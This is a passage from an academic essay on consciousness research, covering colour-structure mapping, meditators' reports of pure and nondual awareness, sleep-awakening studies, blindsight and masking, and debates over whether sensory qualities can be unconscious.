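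In her black-and-white room, Mary could read all 4,371 comparisons in black ink, along with a complete Φ-structure for the sight of a tomato. Jackson noted that a black-and-white lecture could teach her that yellow differs from blue nearly as much as white differs from black. If she still learns something when she sees the tomato, there is more to phenomenal character than structure. Structuralists can answer, as other physicalists do, that she only gains a new concept or ability. But these replies to Mary already exist, and discovering the structure would not have given structuralists a new one.

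### How much can a map of colours explain?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has long urged his colleagues to set the hard problem aside and work on what he calls the "real problem" of explaining, predicting and controlling the features of experience in terms of the brain and body. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, argue that researchers can postpone most of the philosophy if they work on the mapping problem, the problem of working out which organisation goes with which experience. A physicalist, a dualist and a panpsychist could all accept the same map of brain states and colour experiences and disagree only about why it holds.

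The opposite view is that science cannot study phenomenal character at all. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) compares a science of phenomenal consciousness to a science of the meaning of life, arguing that neither subject can be studied from the third-person point of view that science requires. It accepts that research on neural correlates and anaesthesia is good science, but the work on colour suggests that science can study phenomenal character too. Kawakita and colleagues used public data to argue that colours have a different structure for colour-blind people. If the ratings reflect how colours look, that is a finding about phenomenal character.

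However, mapping depends more on philosophy than Chandaria and colleagues hope, because they have to decide how finely to describe the organisation that matters. They distinguish five levels: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, the way a living body regulates itself, and its exchanges with its surroundings. Suppose that Norma and Norman belong to a species with evenly spaced colours. They might behave alike and carry out the same computations, even though Norma's brain state when she looks at the sky is the same as Norman's when he looks at a lemon. If experience depends only on computation, the sky looks the same to both, but if it depends on something finer, their colours may be swapped. They would give the same ratings either way, so no experiment on their ratings could tell us which level to choose.

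People's uneven colours make that case unlikely, but researchers face the same choice whenever they extend the map from people to something with a different make-up, such as Levine's aliens. For current AI language models, Chandaria and colleagues' probabilities of a capacity for consciousness range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which level they treat as decisive and how they read the evidence.

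Within one species, the map could still explain why red looks closer to orange than to blue and why a colour-blind person finds two colours alike, and show which change in the brain makes a reddish experience greenish. Whether these explanations are complete depends on whether Norma's twin is possible. If she is, two different ways of matching colour looks to brain states fit all the data equally well, so part of the mapping problem is as hard as the problem Chandaria and colleagues wanted to set aside.

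## Awareness without content and content without awareness

Some stroke patients understand speech but can hardly speak, and others speak fluently but understand little. Neuropsychologists infer from this that speaking and understanding depend partly on different mechanisms. Similarly, if people can be aware without being aware of anything, and can perceive things without being aware of them, then consciousness and its contents probably need at least partly separate explanations.

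### Pure awareness

Some meditators say that they have been fully awake while they had no thoughts, perceived nothing and lost all sense of time. *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* (Gamma and Metzinger, 2021) describes an online survey of meditators, in five languages, about what this is like. Participants who said they had experienced "pure awareness" chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it on a slider from 0 to 100. For instance, they rated whether they had noticed time passing, whether there was a sense of self, and whether the experience had a quality of "deep, unbounded silence". Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable, and about three-quarters of those came from people who meditated regularly.

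Gamma and Metzinger then grouped questions that people tended to answer alike, settling on 12 groups that together account for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers. One group concerns time, effort and desire, another concerns peace, bliss and silence, and a third concerns an emptiness in which awareness seems to know itself without anyone doing the knowing. People who reported more time and effort tended to report less peace and less emptiness. When asked whether this was the simplest kind of conscious experience they knew, people gave a median answer of 80.

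The survey shows how people describe pure awareness, but it is only indirect evidence that awareness can occur without content, because Gamma and Metzinger deliberately allowed for experiences that also included thoughts or perceptions. Expectation may also have shaped the answers, since many participants knew the traditional descriptions of pure awareness and the questions came partly from the same literature. The answers were also not very consistent. Two questions about a "radiant" quality were almost identical, yet only about half of the participants answered them within 10 points of each other.

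Memory is a more basic difficulty. Some participants may have been recalling events from decades earlier. Gamma and Metzinger also point out that someone who says "I had an experience without a self" is remembering as her own an event that did not seem, at the time, to be happening to anyone. Her memory may have added the self afterwards. If memory can add a self, it can also lose a thought or a sound, so her report may mean only that she remembers being aware and nothing else.

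### Waking people from sleep

Sleep researchers can shorten the delay between an experience and its report to seconds by waking people and questioning them at once. Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, repeatedly woke and questioned seven people over 44 nights. They counted the answer "I was experiencing something but do not remember what" separately.

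Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, recorded 44 healthy adults with 256 scalp electrodes and woke them from N2 sleep, a stage that takes up about half the night. After 432 of the 1,024 awakenings, people remembered an experience. After 364, they thought they had been dreaming but could not say what about. After the other 228, they reported no experience, and the researchers asked whether they had nevertheless had a sense of presence, such as a feeling of being alive or of time passing. On average, people said yes about half the time.

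If these answers are accurate, a good deal of apparently dreamless sleep is conscious in a very simple way. People also rated their sleep as shallower when they reported a sense of presence than when they reported either a dream or complete unconsciousness, so they were probably not answering at random. But someone who felt that she had slept lightly might have inferred that she had been aware. The brain recordings do not help decide this, because the main analysis combined reports of presence with reports of unconsciousness. Besides, a feeling that time is passing has content, since it represents time as passing.

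Waking people quickly does not solve the memory problem either. *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* points out that someone who recalls no dream may have forgotten one, and that something during the day can remind her of a dream she could not recall on waking. Likewise, someone who reports only a bare sense of presence might have dreamed about a crowded railway station and forgotten the rest.

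People's minds can also go blank while they are awake. According to *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, distant parts of the cortex then share less information, and the brain's response to what is in front of the person lacks the usual signs of conscious access. These findings are consistent with a conscious state without content, but also with a brief lapse in consciousness.

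### Awareness without a subject and an object

Some researchers think that pure awareness doesn't require an empty mind. In *nondual awareness*, experience no longer seems divided between a subject and the objects she is aware of. Josipovic (2025), in *Without birth, without death*, argues that this awareness can occur alone or together with the sights and sounds of ordinary waking life. He compares it to a mirror that reflects whatever is in front of it, and thinks that it is present in every experience, though people usually don't notice it.

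Saketh, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, looked for a sign of nondual awareness in the brain. They recorded the brain's electrical activity in advanced meditators, novices and people who had never meditated, both while participants watched their breath and while they did a task on a screen. The researchers measured how long this activity stayed similar to itself by finding the delay at which the signal's correlation with a delayed copy of itself fell to half its maximum. In the novices and non-meditators, this delay was longer when they attended to their breath than when they attended to the screen. In the advanced meditators, it was about the same. 25 advanced meditators, 22 novices and 23 non-meditators also completed a questionnaire, and those with a smaller difference between the two delays tended to report nondual experience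 more strongly.

Participants attended to something in both conditions, so the study is about how experience is organised, not whether it can be empty. It also does not show that nondual awareness is present in everyone. Josipovic bases that claim on contemplatives' reports and more than forty years of personal practice. He thinks logical arguments are of little use against it because nondual awareness does not work through concepts. This makes it hard to see what could count against the claim.

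Other meditators report that experience stopped completely for a time. *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* distinguishes these episodes from nondual awareness, in which experience continues without seeming to belong to anyone. The distinction is clear in principle, but someone who remembers no thoughts, sights or sounds may find it hard to tell which she went through.

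### Is silence a content?

Woods, Windt and colleagues (2023) note in *Subjective Experiences of Committed Meditators Across Practices Aiming for Contentless States* that people often describe contentless experience as complete stillness or silence. But silence seems to be a content. If a room seems silent to someone while a fan is humming, her experience is inaccurate, so it must represent something. An experience of boundless space would likewise be inaccurate about the small room she is sitting in, if it is about the room at all.

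Josipovic would answer that the silence and the space belong to awareness itself, not to anything she perceives. Her experience might then have no representational content, because nothing in the room could make it inaccurate. But it would still feel peaceful or spacious, so it would have a phenomenal character. It would be a problem for representationalists, who think that what an experience represents determines how it feels, unless they could say that awareness represents itself.

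### The empty field

There is also a logical objection to contentless awareness. If being conscious is like being coloured, as Bayne thinks, nobody can be conscious without being conscious in some particular way. Bayne considers this as an objection to the view that consciousness is a single field:

1. Systems centred on the thalamus and brainstem sustain the field, and the cortex supplies most of its contents.
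2. So the field could be active while everything that supplies contents was dormant.
3. The person would then be conscious, but not in any particular way.
4. That is impossible, so there is something wrong with the field model.

Bayne rejects the third step. He argues that there is nothing it is like to have a field that no content has modified, so a person with an empty field would not be conscious. He adds, in a phrase modelled on Kant, that "content that does not occur within a phenomenal field is blind".

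This answers the objection, but it also limits what a theory of the field could explain. Someone who knew exactly how the thalamus and brainstem sustain the field would still not know why anyone is conscious, because consciousness also requires content. There would be two mechanisms to explain, and neither could produce an experience alone.

The logical objection does not show that the meditators are wrong. Pure awareness might be one particular way of being conscious, much as white is one particular colour. Bayne could accept this by saying that something slight, such as a sense of stillness, still modifies the meditator's field, but he could not accept that she is conscious while nothing modifies it. Her report could hardly establish that nothing does, because if she calls the experience silent or luminous, she has already given it a character.

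### Perceiving without awareness

Some evidence for content without awareness comes from people with brain damage. People with blindsight have usually lost part of the visual cortex. If an experimenter persuades them to guess what is in the area where they report seeing nothing, they can do better than chance, even about colours. People with neglect ignore one side of space, usually the left, although their eyes work normally. In extinction, a related condition, the visual cortex still responds to the object that the patient misses. Bayne reports that whether patients saw the object correlated with activity in frontal and parietal areas that support attention and working memory.

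Masking can produce a similar effect in people without brain damage. Rosenthal cites Anthony Marcel's experiment, published in 1983, in which people guessed the colours of masked stimuli with more than 80 per cent accuracy, although they reported not seeing them. Even with only two colours to choose from, random guessing would have been right half the time. The masked colours also affected how people responded to what came next.

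One objection is that these people did see something, but too faintly to mention it. Rosenthal describes an experiment by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues that shows how this could happen. The researchers flashed stimuli so briefly that participants noticed something but could not tell what it was. When participants had to guess, they still identified it well above chance. Rosenthal concludes that they did so unconsciously, but the experiment also shows that a person who says "I didn't see what it was" may have had some experience of it. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people to rate how clearly they saw something and checking whether they still guess correctly when they choose the lowest rating.

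Ned Block suggests that patients with extinction may experience the missed object but be unable to report it. This is harder to test, because the experience would not affect their ratings. Bayne calls this a live option, but assumes for the sake of argument that the patients do not experience the object. If Block is right, extinction is evidence of content without report rather than content without consciousness.

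### Can there be an unconscious red?

If blindsight is unconscious, philosophers can all accept that a patient's brain unconsciously represents a red light, but they disagree about whether her state also has the *sensory quality* of red. This quality is the property that makes seeing red more like seeing orange than like seeing blue. *Conscious and Unconscious Qualities* (Polák 2024) distinguishes two kinds of model. On *unitary* models, phenomenal character exists only in conscious states, so an unconscious quality of red is a contradiction. This is the usual view, and Rosenthal notes that even Freud, who thought that the mental is in itself unconscious, denied that there could be unconscious feelings. On *dual* models, the brain can produce the quality of red unconsciously, and something else then makes it conscious.

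On dual models, the quality of red can occur without consciousness, just as a red shirt is red in a closed drawer. Consciousness makes people aware of the quality but does not create it. If these models are right, Bayne's comparison of being conscious with being coloured fails for sensory qualities, because the quality of red is not a way of being conscious in the way that red is a way of being coloured.

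Jesse Prinz's theory falls between the two. Prinz thinks that one pattern of activity in the cortex gives a perception its quality, and that the perception becomes conscious when the person attends to it and the cells fire in synchrony, at 25 to 70 cycles a second. His theory has two mechanisms, but the perception has no phenomenal character until both are active.

Polák's main argument for a dual model is about causes. Suppose a driver on a long journey brakes for a red light without being conscious of it. She is fully conscious of the next red light and brakes again.

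1. When she is conscious of the light, the quality of red makes her brake.
2. If that quality is absent when she is not conscious of the light, something else must make her brake.
3. Whatever it is probably also occurs when she is conscious of the light, and would be enough to make her brake then too.
4. So either her conscious braking has two causes, each sufficient without the other, or the quality of red does nothing.
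5. Neither is plausible, so the same quality probably makes her brake both times.

Rosenthal similarly argues that if purely neural properties explained how people discriminate colours unconsciously, they could also explain conscious discrimination, and conscious qualities would then be "causally idle".

This argument is weaker than it looks. A torch lying on a pile of papers holds them down whether it is on or off, but that doesn't show that it contains unlit light when it is off, or that its light does nothing when it is on. Similarly, a process that represents red could make the driver brake whether or not she is conscious of the red light, and the conscious look of red could consist of that process and something more. The extra part might let her remember the light or mention it to a passenger. Supporters of a unitary model would have to accept that the extra part contributes nothing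 to the braking, which is surprising but not absurd.

Rosenthal also argues that consciousness is not our only way of knowing about qualities, which would remove the main reason for thinking that they must be conscious. People can often tell from someone's behaviour that she is in pain, and the state they learn about is the one she feels. Psychologists can also map a person's quality space whether or not she is conscious of the differences she detects. Supporters of a unitary model can reply that we recognise another person's pain only because we take her to be conscious of it, and that the map shows which stimuli her brain can distinguish, not how anything looks to her.

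Rosenthal's most striking evidence is a 2014 experiment in which Liam Norman and colleagues showed people a coloured stimulus and then a mask that kept them from seeing it. The unseen stimulus affected people's responses to the mask if the two had the same surface colour, but not if they matched only in the light they reflected. The visual system must allow for the lighting to work out a surface's colour, so unconscious vision evidently does more than register wavelengths. Rosenthal concludes that the unseen stimulus produced a colour quality, but the brain might have represented the surface colour without the representation having any such quality.

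Part of the dispute is about words. Polák accepts that there is nothing it is like to have an unconscious quality, and admits to using "phenomenality" in a narrower sense than supporters of unitary models do. If phenomenal character is how an experience feels, it is always conscious on both kinds of model. The remaining disagreement is whether a perception already has its sensory quality before it becomes conscious. It would be hard to maintain that the quality stays the same when a perception becomes conscious if experiments showed that colours people perceive unconsciously have a very different pattern of similarities from colours they see consciously.

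### One explanation or two?

The theories give different accounts of what has to be explained:

| Theory | Can sensory qualities be unconscious? | What gives a perception the quality of red? | What makes the perception conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict unitary model | No | Whatever makes it conscious in a reddish way | The same thing |
| Prinz | No | A pattern of activity in the cortex, once the perception is conscious | Attention and synchronised firing |
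| Rosenthal | Yes | Its place in the quality space of colours | The person's awareness of it |
| Polák | Yes | Its place in the quality space of colours | A general mechanism that serves all the senses |

On a strict unitary model, one explanation covers both the existence of an experience and its phenomenal character, though supporters would still need a separate account of what unconscious perceptions represent. Dual models require two explanations. The one for sensory qualities is more manageable, but largely because it leaves out how anything feels. An unconscious quality of red feels like nothing, so a dual theorist still has to explain why it feels like anything, and why it feels reddish, once it becomes conscious.

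Polák speculates that a conscious perception has *vividness* as well as a sensory quality. On this model, every conscious experience is vivid to some degree, whatever it is about, and vividness depends partly on how awake the person is. Unconscious perceptions, such as that of a masked colour, have no vividness. The model describes the difference between conscious and unconscious perception, but it does not explain why a brain process should be vivid to anyone. Vividness resembles the pure awareness that meditators report, but on Polák's model an experience needs a sensory quality too. If a meditator could be conscious without any sensory quality, the model would have to change.
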